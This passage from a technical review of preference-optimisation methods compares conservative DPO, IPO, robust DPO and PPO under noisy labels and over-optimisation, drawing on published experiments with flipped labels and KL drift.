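One possible explanation is the strength of the training signal. At ε = 0.4, the factor s, which sets how strongly a label counts, is 0.2 for the conservative loss, 1 for the ordinary loss and 5 for the robust loss. The final DPO scores fit this explanation, rising with s from 0.83 to 0.88 to 0.99. The PPO scores don't, since they fall from 0.87 with the conservative reward model to 0.78 with the ordinary one, then rise to 0.94 with the robust one.

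The difference could come from the reward model memorising mislabelled pairs. The ordinary reward model has no finite target for the reward gap on a single label, so it may give some mislabelled pairs large gaps. PPO would exploit these errors because it searches for high-scoring text, which DPO does not do. At ε = 0.4, the conservative loss limits the target gap to 0.41, which leaves PPO smaller errors to exploit. But the robust reward model has no finite target either and it did best, and 1.6 passes give a model limited opportunity to memorise individual pairs.

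The gain from smoothing could also be chance. PPO results often vary between runs, and the ordinary PPO score may have been unusually low. The conservative versions of PPO and DPO score similarly (0.87 and 0.83), while the uncorrected baselines differ more (0.78 and 0.88). The robust reward model's advantage over the ordinary one is larger than the gain from smoothing and agrees with the theory. Confirming the benefit of smoothing would require repeated runs.

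### Finding the suspect labels first

Real datasets don't come with a known error rate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, therefore tried to find the wrong labels before correcting them. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, each with the pairs in a different random order. For every pair, they computed the preference strength, which is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, averaged over the ten models. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative preference strength, meaning that the models on average gave the rejected response a higher reward even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

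The method was checked against GPT-4's labels on a validation set, sorted by preference strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the strongest group, 54.4% in a group near zero and 16.4% in the weakest, where it preferred the response originally labeled as rejected about five times out of six.

They then divided the training data into ten equal parts by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the weakest 20% made these pairs useful for training, which is good evidence that many of the labels were wrong. But the GPT-4 results suggest that labels on pairs with a preference strength near zero are correct only about half the time, so reversing every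 label below zero would also introduce errors.

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the smoothed loss used by Wang and colleagues is the conservative loss. In their main comparison, however, Wang and colleagues smoothed only the pairs with negative preference strength. They also added an adaptive margin, which requires a larger reward gap when the ten models indicate a clearer difference. (The printed formula puts this margin outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training, but it presumably belongs inside.) The results therefore don't show how well smoothing every pair with a constant ε would work. Wang and colleagues also report trying traditional methods for noisy labels, which usually ignore differences between examples, and consider them poorly suited to preference data.

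Smoothing a suspect label limits its harm, but the training target still favours the response that is probably worse. Reversing the label corrects it if it was wrong, but introduces an error if it was right. Wang and colleagues tested both approaches, and both gave stable accuracy on the original validation set, the GPT-4-labelled set and the pairs where the original and GPT-4 labels agreed. The ordinary reward model scored higher on the original set, peaking at about 4,500 steps before declining, but its accuracy fluctuated on the other two sets. Wang and colleagues attribute its higher score on the original set to overfitting the noise in those labels.

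Smoothing also helped on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, where the labels are most likely to be right. Without it, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues think the model was learning superficial patterns from these easy pairs. The benefit on these pairs can't come mainly from correcting mistakes, which supports the view that smoothing is a general regulariser.

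The PPO runs are the most relevant to late instability. Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty to see how each reward model affected training without it. With the ordinary reward model and one that had only the adaptive margin, the KL divergence from the reference model rose rapidly late in training and fluctuated widely. With the three reward models that reversed or smoothed suspect labels, it rose linearly, and the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how predictable the text is, stayed relatively stable.

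Correcting labels made the drift steadier but didn't stop it. Without a KL penalty, the objective doesn't limit how far the language model can drift, even if the reward model is accurate on its training data.

GPT-4-turbo judged the final models. The corrected reward models clearly improved responses to harmful prompts, with smaller improvements on 100 ordinary requests for help. GPT-4 had also labelled one of the validation sets, so the evaluation isn't fully independent of the earlier checks.

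In the same work, Wang and colleagues treat unfamiliar text as a separate problem. As PPO changes the language model, the reward model becomes worse at telling the language model's new responses apart. They propose MetaRM, which samples responses from the changed model and temporarily adjusts the reward model to separate their scores more widely. From that adjusted state, it computes the gradient on the original preference pairs and uses it to update the reward model. MetaRM uses no new labels and doesn't try to correct old ones, and it would be useful even if all the old labels were correct.

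*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) softens labels gradually by moving them part of the way towards the reward model's predictions after each pass through the data. The targets therefore change during training and can differ between pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the method addresses reward model overfitting in general and doesn't deal with noisy data.

### Clipping limits a step, not a preference

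PPO's clipping rule looks similar to the conservative DPO loss because both stop moving the policy further in the same direction past some point. PPO papers usually write the clip range as ε, which denotes the error rate in conservative DPO, so we write the clip range as δ here.

During a PPO update, the language model has written some text, and the algorithm changes the probability of each token in it. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The advantage A measures how much better the outcome was than the value model had predicted. PPO maximises the average of

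min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A),

where the clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. If A is positive, the objective stops increasing once ρ exceeds 1 + δ. If A is negative, it stops increasing once ρ falls below 1 − δ. In both cases the gradient for that token becomes zero. If the token has moved in the unfavourable direction, the gradient remains, so training can still correct the mistake.

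For example, with δ = 0.2 and a positive advantage, PPO raises the token's probability until it is 20% higher than before. If updates to other tokens raise it further, PPO doesn't lower it again, whereas conservative DPO moves a pair back toward its target once the pair has passed it.

The limits also apply to different quantities. PPO clips the change in each token's probability since the latest batch of text was sampled, and the next batch starts from the new probabilities. A token whose probability rises 20% in each of 20 batches ends up 38 times as likely. Even within one batch, if all 100 tokens of a response reach the 20% limit, the response's log-probability rises by 18.2, not far below the conservative DPO target of 22.0 for a margin at β = ε = 0.1. The clip range therefore doesn't limit how far the model moves from the reference model over a whole run, so PPO-style training has to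 use the KL penalty for that.

| Mechanism | What it acts on | Starting point | Effect beyond the limit | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | Each token the model has just written | The model at the latest batch | No further push | Total drift over many batches |
| Conservative DPO | The difference between two stored responses | The reference model | Pull back towards the target | Both responses falling together, and all other text |
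| KL penalty in PPO | Text the model writes | The reference model | No fixed limit, but a rising cost | Any drift that earns enough reward |

PPO's clipping doesn't correct wrong labels, because it takes the advantage as given and the advantage comes from the reward model. If the reward model has learned to give higher scores to some kind of worse response, clipping makes the language model move toward those responses in smaller steps, but doesn't change the direction of training.

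## Whether a finite target prevents over-optimisation

Conservative DPO has no KL penalty on the text the model writes, so the hope that it prevents a late decline in quality has to rest on its finite target. The argument has four steps:

1. On every pair, the loss is lowest at a finite margin.
2. Margins on the training pairs therefore stay bounded.
3. A model with bounded margins stays near the reference model.
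4. A model near the reference model doesn't write worse responses.

The first step of the argument holds for any ε above zero, because the loss has zero slope only at σ(z) = 1 − ε. The other steps concern a whole training run, in which thousands of pairs share parameters and the model can generate text that appears in none of the pairs.

### How tightly the target bounds the margins

Unlike ordinary DPO, conservative DPO keeps the margins bounded on average. The conservative loss on a pair is always at least ε|z|, so the average of |z| over the training pairs can't exceed the average loss divided by ε. Every run starts with a loss of 0.693. If the loss never rises above that, the average |z| is at most 6.93 at ε = 0.1, which is an average |h| of 69 at β = 0.1. A lower loss gives a tighter limit. Because the loss is convex, an average loss of 0.4 limits the mean margin to about 38.

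Shared parameters weaken the guarantee for individual pairs. If 1% of pairs had a scaled margin of 50 (h = 500 at β = 0.1), they would add only about 0.05 to the average loss. Training might leave these margins large if narrowing them raised the loss on other pairs.

In a finite run, quality may peak long before the margins reach the target. In the DPO run that Agarwal and colleagues describe, the average margin ended at about 73 with β = 0.1, so a target of 22.0 would have made a difference. But at β = 0.01 the target is 220. A small β also lets a model drift furthest, so the target is highest in the runs that most need a limit. At h = 22 and β = 0.01, a pair's weight is 0.445 under DPO and 0.345 under conservative DPO, and both losses are still widening the margin. Optimisers such as RMSProp and Adam rescale each update by the recent size of the gradient, which removes much of the remaining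 difference between the two losses' updates.

### Equal margins, very different models

Bounded margins don't guarantee that a model stays close to the reference model, even when there are only three responses. In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues consider a prompt with responses y₁, y₂ and y₃, and a dataset in which y₁ and y₂ are each preferred to the other once. A model that splits its probability evenly between y₁ and y₂ minimises the DPO loss. So does a model that writes y₃ almost every time, provided it splits the remaining probability evenly between y₁ and y₂.

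The conservative loss has the same ambiguity even when no labels contradict each other. Suppose the reference model is uniform, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, one annotator has preferred y₁ to y₂, and nobody has rated y₃.

| Model | π(y₁) | π(y₂) | π(y₃) | h | Conservative loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Nearest model at the target | 0.523 | 0.058 | 0.419 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.23 |
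| Never writes y₃ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.77 |
| Almost always writes y₃ | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 1.04 |

The last three models all reach the target exactly, but the final one gives 99% of its probability to y₃, a response nobody rated. Its KL divergence looks modest only because a uniform reference model caps the divergence at log 3, or 1.10. If the reference model wrote y₃ once in a million times and split the remaining probability evenly between the other two responses, the divergence would be 0.37 for the model that never writes y₃ and 13.6 for the model that almost always writes it.

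The last model would be the exact optimum of the original objective, reward minus a KL penalty, if the reward of y₃ were 4.7 higher than that of y₁. A comparison between y₁ and y₂ contains no information about the reward of y₃, and the conservative target doesn't add any.

If a prompt has K possible responses, it takes K − 1 independent margins to determine the model's probabilities for them, so one margin is enough only when K is two. A real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses and usually one rated pair. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that the rated pairs don't fully determine the model, using an argument from earlier work on preference learning. The loss depends on the model only through differences in log-probability within the rated pairs, so any change that preserves those differences leaves the loss unchanged. Under mild conditions, infinitely many minima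 therefore assign probability to responses outside the data. The result covers losses that are convex functions of the scaled margin, including the conservative loss.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the ambiguity to a regulariser inside the DPO loss. They split the loss into the regulariser, which doesn't depend on the label, and a part that does. For a single pair, the regulariser is log(2cosh(z/2)), the term that DPO shares with conservative and robust DPO. If training could average the regulariser over every pair of possible responses, the average would be lowest only when the model matched the reference model. In practice, training averages it over only the rated pairs, and adding the same amount to the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair leaves it unchanged.

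Conservative DPO shrinks the part of the loss that depends on the label. At ε = 0.1, this is the same as multiplying the regulariser by 1.25, apart from the overall scale of the loss. Conservative DPO therefore regularises the rated pairs more strongly but doesn't extend the regulariser to any other text.

### Whether training finds the distant models

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether gradient descent reaches the bad solutions in a toy problem with three choices at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three of the sequences and then trained it on a single preference pair. The network tended to move a large share of its probability to sequences outside the data with DPO, IPO and SLiC (a method with a hinge loss), and with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. IPO's finite target therefore did not keep the probability on the pair. Repeated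 DPO runs with the same settings ended in different places, as expected if the loss does not determine a single outcome.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in a bag-of-words model, which chooses every word independently and ignores word order. When the chosen and rejected responses have the same length, DPO raises the scores of words that are more common in the chosen response and lowers those of words more common in the rejected one. Probability therefore moves towards responses that repeat the word whose count in the chosen response most exceeds its count in the rejected one.

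Their proofs concern ordinary DPO, but in this model the conservative loss changes the parameters in the same direction and stops at its target. For example, in a language of four equally likely words, where "tea is good" is the chosen response and "tea is bad" is the rejected one, training raises the score of "good" and lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount.

| Loss and settings | Target h | Probability of "tea is good" | Probability of "good good good" |
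|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Conservative DPO, β = 1, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.020 | 0.18 |
| Conservative DPO, β = 0.1, ε = 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.008 | 0.48 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 5 | 0.004 | 0.62 |
| Conservative DPO, β = 0.1, ε = 0.1 | 22.0 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999 |

The label is correct in every row and training reaches its target exactly. With the smallest target, the chosen response becomes slightly more likely, but with the target that conservative DPO sets at β = ε = 0.1, the model repeats one word almost every time. So a finite target limits drift in this model only if it is small.

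The example exaggerates the damage because a real language model takes context into account, so it can learn to prefer "good" after "tea is" without repeating it everywhere. Fisch and colleagues conclude that the chosen response loses probability fastest when it closely resembles the rejected one. Stopping training early enough to protect such pairs may leave the model undertrained on pairs whose responses are clearly different.

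They also analyse the opposite extreme, in which every response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. In the limit, DPO then gives every rejected response zero probability. Almost all the probability can go to unseen responses, as long as each chosen response keeps a nonzero amount. Under the conservative loss, each rejected response keeps a fixed fraction of the probability of the chosen response in its pair, but the combined probability of the two can still shrink towards zero.

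### Summaries that got better and then worse

Rafailov and colleagues ran the main test on real language models, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass through 92,000 preference pairs, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each, for 63 configurations. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset. A sample of that size has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between runs could be due to chance, but the overall pattern was consistent.

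For all three losses, quality first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. The researchers fitted the win rate with a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had introduced for reward models:

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, though a quadratic in d did about as well. The fit supports the hump shape more than it supports this particular formula.

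Runs with a small β usually did best after about a quarter of the data and then declined as the KL divergence kept rising. With 128 pairs per batch, a quarter of the data took about 180 steps, which was only 30 steps after the learning rate finished warming up. At that point the model had trained on no pair more than once, so it couldn't have memorised wrong labels through repeated passes, though it could still have learned bad general patterns from them.

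In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that over-optimisation doesn't require wrong labels. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on summarisation pairs labelled by a "gold" reward model and judged the results with the same model, so there were no reversed labels to correct. At β = 0.01, DPO still over-optimised, and most of the methods they compared performed best after training on 30–40% of the data.

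Model size also mattered. In the Pythia experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model under the same settings and began to decline almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to decline. DPO and SLiC also over-optimised with Gemma 2 2B on HH-RLHF, so the pattern isn't limited to Pythia or to summaries.

At the same β, IPO usually stayed closer to the reference model than the other two losses did and declined less in performance. At 6.9 billion parameters, its performance declined little or not at all. In the smaller models, its finite target reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

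SLiC has no single target, but its loss here, max(0, 1 − βh), stops pushing on a pair once h reaches 1/β, which was also IPO's target in these runs. SLiC still performed about as well as DPO and over-optimised in much the same way. A model can therefore lose quality even when its loss stops widening margins at a finite point. IPO's advantage may come from how strongly it pulls margins back towards the target.

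### How far IPO can stand in for conservative DPO

The Pythia experiments did not include conservative DPO. IPO is the closest substitute because it also has a finite target, and the ambiguity in the three-response example affects both losses equally.

Two differences suggest that conservative DPO would drift further than IPO at the same β. First, the Pythia runs used an IPO target of 1/β, while the conservative target at ε = 0.1 is 2.2/β. The two targets are equal at ε ≈ 0.27, a much higher error rate than many developers would assume. Second, when margins are far beyond the target, conservative DPO pulls them back more weakly than IPO does, though SLiC doesn't pull them back at all.

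A developer could compensate for the larger target by raising β, so the comparison at equal β isn't decisive. Given IPO's good result at 6.9 billion parameters, conservative DPO may also be stable in large models. But if IPO declined in the smaller models despite its smaller target and stronger pull, conservative DPO would probably decline there too at a similar β. Direct evidence on conservative DPO comes mostly from runs with deliberately flipped labels, where wrong labels and drift can both reduce quality.

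### What staying near the reference model protects

The last step of the argument, that a model close to the reference model will keep its quality, is partly right. In the Pythia experiments, models that stayed close enough to the reference model did not pass the peak in quality. But how close is close enough depends on the model and the task, and someone has to judge the outputs to find the peak.

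A model can stay close to the reference model and still learn the wrong thing, whether from a reversed label or from an annotator habit such as preferring longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a response predicted its log-probability ratio to the reference model. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features first. Adding a length penalty to the training loss changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

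Not every movement away from the reference model is harmful. Some fall in the log-probability of the chosen responses, which worries many developers, is to be expected during DPO if supervised fine-tuning has trained the reference model on those responses. Those responses then resemble the reference model's own samples, so their average log-ratio is roughly −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is zero at the start of DPO and negative afterwards. In the Pythia runs, quality improved as this ratio began to fall and declined only after it had fallen further.

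Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar middle range in larger models. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings each. The two datasets were UltraFeedback, with 62,600 pairs, and a private set of more than 100,000. A reward model compared the models' outputs on 433 prompts with those of systems such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o.

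Neither a higher likelihood for the chosen response nor a wider gap between the two responses reliably improved the outputs. In the 7-billion-parameter runs on UltraFeedback, DPO and IPO models with very wide gaps got worse after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the data. The best models had moderate likelihoods for both responses. Models with a lower likelihood for the chosen response tended to produce more varied outputs, which helped up to a point, while those with a higher one tended to recall facts better on two question-answering tests. Adding a loss term that directly supports the chosen response made little difference when it left the likelihood unchanged, and too high a likelihood could reduce quality. These results are a reason for caution about methods such as C2-DPO, which raise the chosen response's probability.

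Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that developers can track without judging outputs. The first is the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability among them. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose early in training and later fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in quality. The researchers think that by then the tokens of the chosen responses had become too unlikely and others had replaced them. The second sign is a fall in the combined probability of the top ten tokens, which preceded or accompanied worse outputs under the hinge loss. After such a fall, the model picks unusual tokens more often and may switch languages mid-answer. Either measure would be useful in a conservative DPO run, because the training loss can be exactly at its minimum in all these cases.

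### Penalties that cover more than the pair

If the problem is text outside the rated pairs, one remedy is to make the loss depend on that text. Guo and colleagues describe a regulariser that does this, but its full form would require a calculation over every possible response. They approximate it by combining all unrated responses into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the rated responses. The approximation needs only probabilities that DPO already computes.

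In the three-response example, y₃ becomes the hyper response. With equal weight on the three responses and a coefficient of 2 on the regulariser, the loss has its minimum at about (0.63, 0.11, 0.26), so y₃ stays near its reference probability of 0.33. If the coefficient is too small (here, below 1.125), no minimum exists. Guo and colleagues prove that, when a minimum exists, the total probability of the unrated responses is fixed. The method doesn't control how that total is divided, so a single bad response could still take probability from other unrated ones. Guo and colleagues report results comparable to or better than DPO's.

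Fisch and colleagues take a different route through an explicit reward model. Their distillation loss is

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βh)²,

where r is the score from a reward model and h is the margin of y₁ over y₂. Each pair therefore has its own target, equal to the difference in reward divided by β. IPO is the special case in which the chosen response always scores 1 and the rejected one 0. Since the reward model supplies the targets, the pairs don't need labels, and a developer could add newly sampled responses to cover more of what the model might write. If the pairs cover every possible response, the loss has the same solution as the original objective. In their experiments, however, they apply it to the preference pairs already in the dataset.

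They also add a penalty of γ · KL(π₀ ‖ π) to either DPO or the distillation loss. PPO-style training uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The penalty here averages over text from the reference model, which doesn't change during training, so it doesn't require repeated sampling from the model being trained. They derive it from a pessimistic objective that maximises the model's gain over the reference model under the least favourable of several plausible reward models.

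If added to the conservative loss with a small weight, the penalty would select (0.6, 0.067, 0.333) in the three-response example. This leaves the probability of y₃ unchanged and brings the pair to its target. But the reversed divergence penalises new text only weakly. If a model gave 10% of its probability to responses that have zero probability under the reference model, and scaled everything else down evenly, the penalty would be only 0.105γ, while the usual KL penalty would be infinite.

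To test these methods, Fisch and colleagues created a misleading pattern in correctly labelled data. They relabelled the Reddit summaries with the same reward model they used for evaluation, then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs in which the longer summary won increased in equal steps from 20% in one set to 80% in another. They trained PaLM 2 models for 10,000 steps, or about five passes. Distillation, especially with the pessimistic penalty, did much better than DPO and IPO when the data were biased and about as well when they weren't. No assumed error rate would have fixed this bias, because it came from the selection of pairs rather than from wrong labels. The researchers used a validation set to choose which model to keep, so the comparison provides little evidence about what would happen if training continued.

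### Reweighting pairs and adjusting β

The importance-sampling method of Nguyen and colleagues reweights the preference pairs without changing the dataset. It builds on Tang and colleagues' observation that the squared penalty in DPO matches the KL penalty only if the pairs come from the model being trained. On pairs from the reference model, the gradient of the squared penalty has two parts. One moves each response back towards its reference probability. The other lowers the probability of every response, more strongly the further the model has moved from the reference. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the penalty itself shifts probability towards unseen text. But if every response has lost the same share of its probability, the two parts cancel, so the penalty neither adds to the fall nor reverses it.

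Their correction multiplies the loss on each pair by

(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) · (π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)),

with a cap to prevent a few pairs from dominating. (The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, but a cap needs the smaller.) The multiplier starts at 1. In the three-response example, it is 0.81 for the model that never writes y₃ and 0.00008 for the model that almost always does. It can fall quickly for long responses. For the invented pair in the first section, it is 0.37 in the "early" row and below one in a million by the "later" row, where h is only 10.

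The method therefore works much like automatic early stopping. As both responses in a pair become unlikely, the pair loses its influence on training, so drift from the reference model slows. On the gold-model summaries at β = 0.01, training settled at a KL divergence of about 30, and the win rate held steady or kept improving over two passes while most other methods declined. The method doesn't keep every model close to the reference, however. At β = 0.1, it moved further away than the other methods did and produced better summaries.

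The next table gives results after one pass over ordinary preference data at β = 0.05. The first two rows show win rates against the chosen responses in HH-RLHF. The last two show results on two general chatbot benchmarks for models trained on UltraFeedback. χPO is a variant of DPO that more strongly penalises moving away from the reference model.

| Evaluation | DPO | χPO | Importance sampling |
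|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward model as judge | 81.8% | 81.3% | 84.6% |
| HH-RLHF, GPT-4 as judge | 71.1% | 67.2% | 74.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 5.8% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| MT-Bench score | 5.39 | 5.09 | 5.44 |

The method's gains over DPO are about three percentage points on HH-RLHF and small on the chatbot benchmarks. Its stability at low β is stronger evidence in its favour. χPO was the only other method that avoided over-optimisation at low β.

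*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts β separately for each pair. In its method, ε-DPO, ε is the size of a trial change in β and is unrelated to label errors. For each pair, the method estimates how the log-odds between the two responses would change if β were slightly smaller or larger, by extrapolating from the outputs of the current model and the reference model. The pair gets β/(1 + ε) if a smaller β would separate the responses more clearly, and β/(1 − ε) if a larger one would. The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

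With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, ε-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.3% for DPO and 35.6% for IPO. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 35.6%, 26.8% and 20.3%. The results on Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark, were less clear. With Llama, ε-DPO scored 36.7% against DPO's 32.6%, but with Mistral it beat DPO by less than a point and scored below several other methods. The DPO and IPO figures come from an earlier paper, so small differences in evaluation could affect the comparison. IPO's low scores also show that a loss less prone to over-optimisation can still produce a weaker model.

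Lee and colleagues set out to relax the KL penalty where that helps, and a larger ε made the KL divergence grow faster, so these benchmark gains don't come from tighter control of drift. In a separate test with Gemma 2 2B on HH-RLHF, the best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model across runs at four values of β. At a similar KL divergence, ε-DPO also beat TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. This is evidence that ε-DPO improves the model more for a given amount of drift, but it doesn't show that ε-DPO limits drift.

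Wrong labels could be a weakness of the method. It tends to raise β on pairs with small margins, which are likely to include mislabelled pairs, and this strengthens their gradient. Combining the method with a conservative loss might help, as might applying the importance-sampling multiplier to that loss. Lee and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Fisch and colleagues all left conservative DPO out of their baselines, so how it compares with methods that target drift directly is an open question.

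## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

The over-optimisation experiments in the previous section did not include conservative DPO, and most used preference data in which nobody knows which labels are wrong. To test a remedy for wrong labels, researchers therefore flip a known share of labels at random. Chowdhury and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Qu and colleagues each ran conservative DPO on such data. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) does not test conservative DPO, but it gives the most careful account of how ordinary DPO responds to flipped labels.

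| Study | Model | Share flipped | Training length | Scores given | Judge | Conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, film reviews | GPT-2 Large | 40% | 1,000 steps, about 1.6 passes | Every 200 steps | Sentiment classifier | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | T5-Large | 5–50% | Not stated | End only | Gold reward model | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B | 0, 20, 40% | Up to three passes | End only, except for DPO and their own method | GPT-4 | Yes |
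| Qu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 20, 30, 40% | One pass | End only | GPT-5.1 | Yes |

Only the film-review experiment follows conservative DPO through training.

### Film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped

The task and data are the same as in the PPO comparison described earlier, where a sentiment classifier supplies both the true reward and the correct labels. Chowdhury and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs in batches of 16, with β = 0.1. The table gives the mean reward and its standard deviation. SLiC is the hinge-loss method from the previous section.

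| Steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | Conservative DPO | IPO | SLiC | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.26 | 0.84 ± 0.36 | 0.85 ± 0.35 | 0.94 ± 0.22 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 400 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.43 | 0.82 ± 0.37 | 0.83 ± 0.37 | 0.88 ± 0.31 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 600 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.88 ± 0.32 | 0.82 ± 0.38 | 0.84 ± 0.36 | 0.90 ± 0.29 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 800 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.88 ± 0.32 | 0.83 ± 0.36 | 0.83 ± 0.37 | 0.89 ± 0.30 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
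| 1,000 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.88 ± 0.32 | 0.83 ± 0.37 | 0.82 ± 0.38 | 0.90 ± 0.29 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |

Conservative DPO scores between 0.82 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, while DPO drops from 0.93 to 0.72 and then recovers to 0.88. Conservative DPO scores higher than DPO only at step 400 and trails it by 0.05 to 0.09 at the other four checkpoints.

DPO's score drops too early for this to be the late decline that people hope conservative DPO will prevent. The first pass through the data ends at step 625, so at step 400 the model had not seen any pair twice and couldn't have memorised wrong labels through repetition. Its score doesn't change from step 600 onwards. The run also lasted only 1.6 passes, which left little time for memorisation to show.

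The drop may have more to do with the learning rate. The paper lists 0.001 for the DPO family, whereas Liang and colleagues tried rates between 0.0000001 and 0.00001 on larger models and found that 0.000001 worked best. A rate of 0.001 is common when training changes only a small set of added parameters, but the paper doesn't mention adding any.

The standard deviations are large because most reviews score close to 0 or 1, as in the PPO runs. If each mean covers several hundred reviews, the sampling error is about 0.02, and the final gap between DPO and conservative DPO is probably not due to chance in which reviews were sampled. A second training run could still give a different gap. The paper reports no repeated runs, and DPO's score moved by 0.21 between two checkpoints.

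Conservative DPO probably scores lower because its margins stop growing very early. If similar pairs share a margin, training settles at the margin that minimizes the average loss over correct and flipped labels. The next table gives that margin for each loss at β = 0.1 with 40% of labels flipped. It assumes that conservative and robust DPO both used ε = 0.4, which the paper implies but doesn't state for conservative DPO.

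| Loss | Margin h with the lowest average loss | Reward at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 10 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | No limit | 0.99 |

The rewards follow the margins closely. Conservative DPO and IPO settle at nearly the same margin, and their scores are within 0.02 of each other at every checkpoint. This explanation is based on only one run per loss, but it also accounts for why conservative DPO is steady, since it reaches a margin of 0.8 in few steps and has little left to learn after that.

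If this is right, β matters as much as the choice of loss. At β = 0.02, conservative DPO would settle at a margin of about 4, the same margin DPO settles at with β = 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues list a single β for the whole DPO family, so their table compares different strengths of regularisation as well as different ways of handling noise.

They report no KL divergence alongside these rewards, although Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL on the same kind of task in the original DPO paper. The omission matters most for robust DPO because its loss has no finite target. A model that wrote the same glowing review after every opening would also score 0.99, since the classifier measures only sentiment. The scores therefore can't show whether the model stayed close to the reference model or collapsed into repetitive praise.

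### Dialogue with the labels as recorded

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on HH-RLHF without adding any flips. Since the true error rate is unknown, they ran robust DPO with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, tracked its accuracy on test pairs and chose 0.1. They used the same value for conservative DPO. The table shows how much each method improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses.

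| Model | Judge | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-13B-chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The three methods rank in the same order as in the film reviews, with conservative DPO last. But the ε that suits robust DPO may not suit conservative DPO, because the robust loss subtracts a linear term and the conservative loss adds one. A fair test would have tuned ε separately for each method. The researchers also don't report how many test prompts the judges saw, so the sampling error of these gaps is unknown.

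The best ε, 0.1, is well below the error rate of more than 25% that Im and Li cite for HH-RLHF. This is further evidence that a tuned ε doesn't estimate how often annotators err. The test labels contain errors too, so a model gains some test accuracy by agreeing with annotators' systematic mistakes.

### How quality falls as more labels flip

Gao and colleagues tested how much damage a given share of wrong labels does. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. The model then generated eight responses to each prompt, which made four pairs. A "gold" reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the correct labels. After DPO training at β = 0.5, they used the same reward model to compare the outputs with those of the starting model. Each result averages five to ten runs with different random seeds, more than any of the other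 three studies reports.

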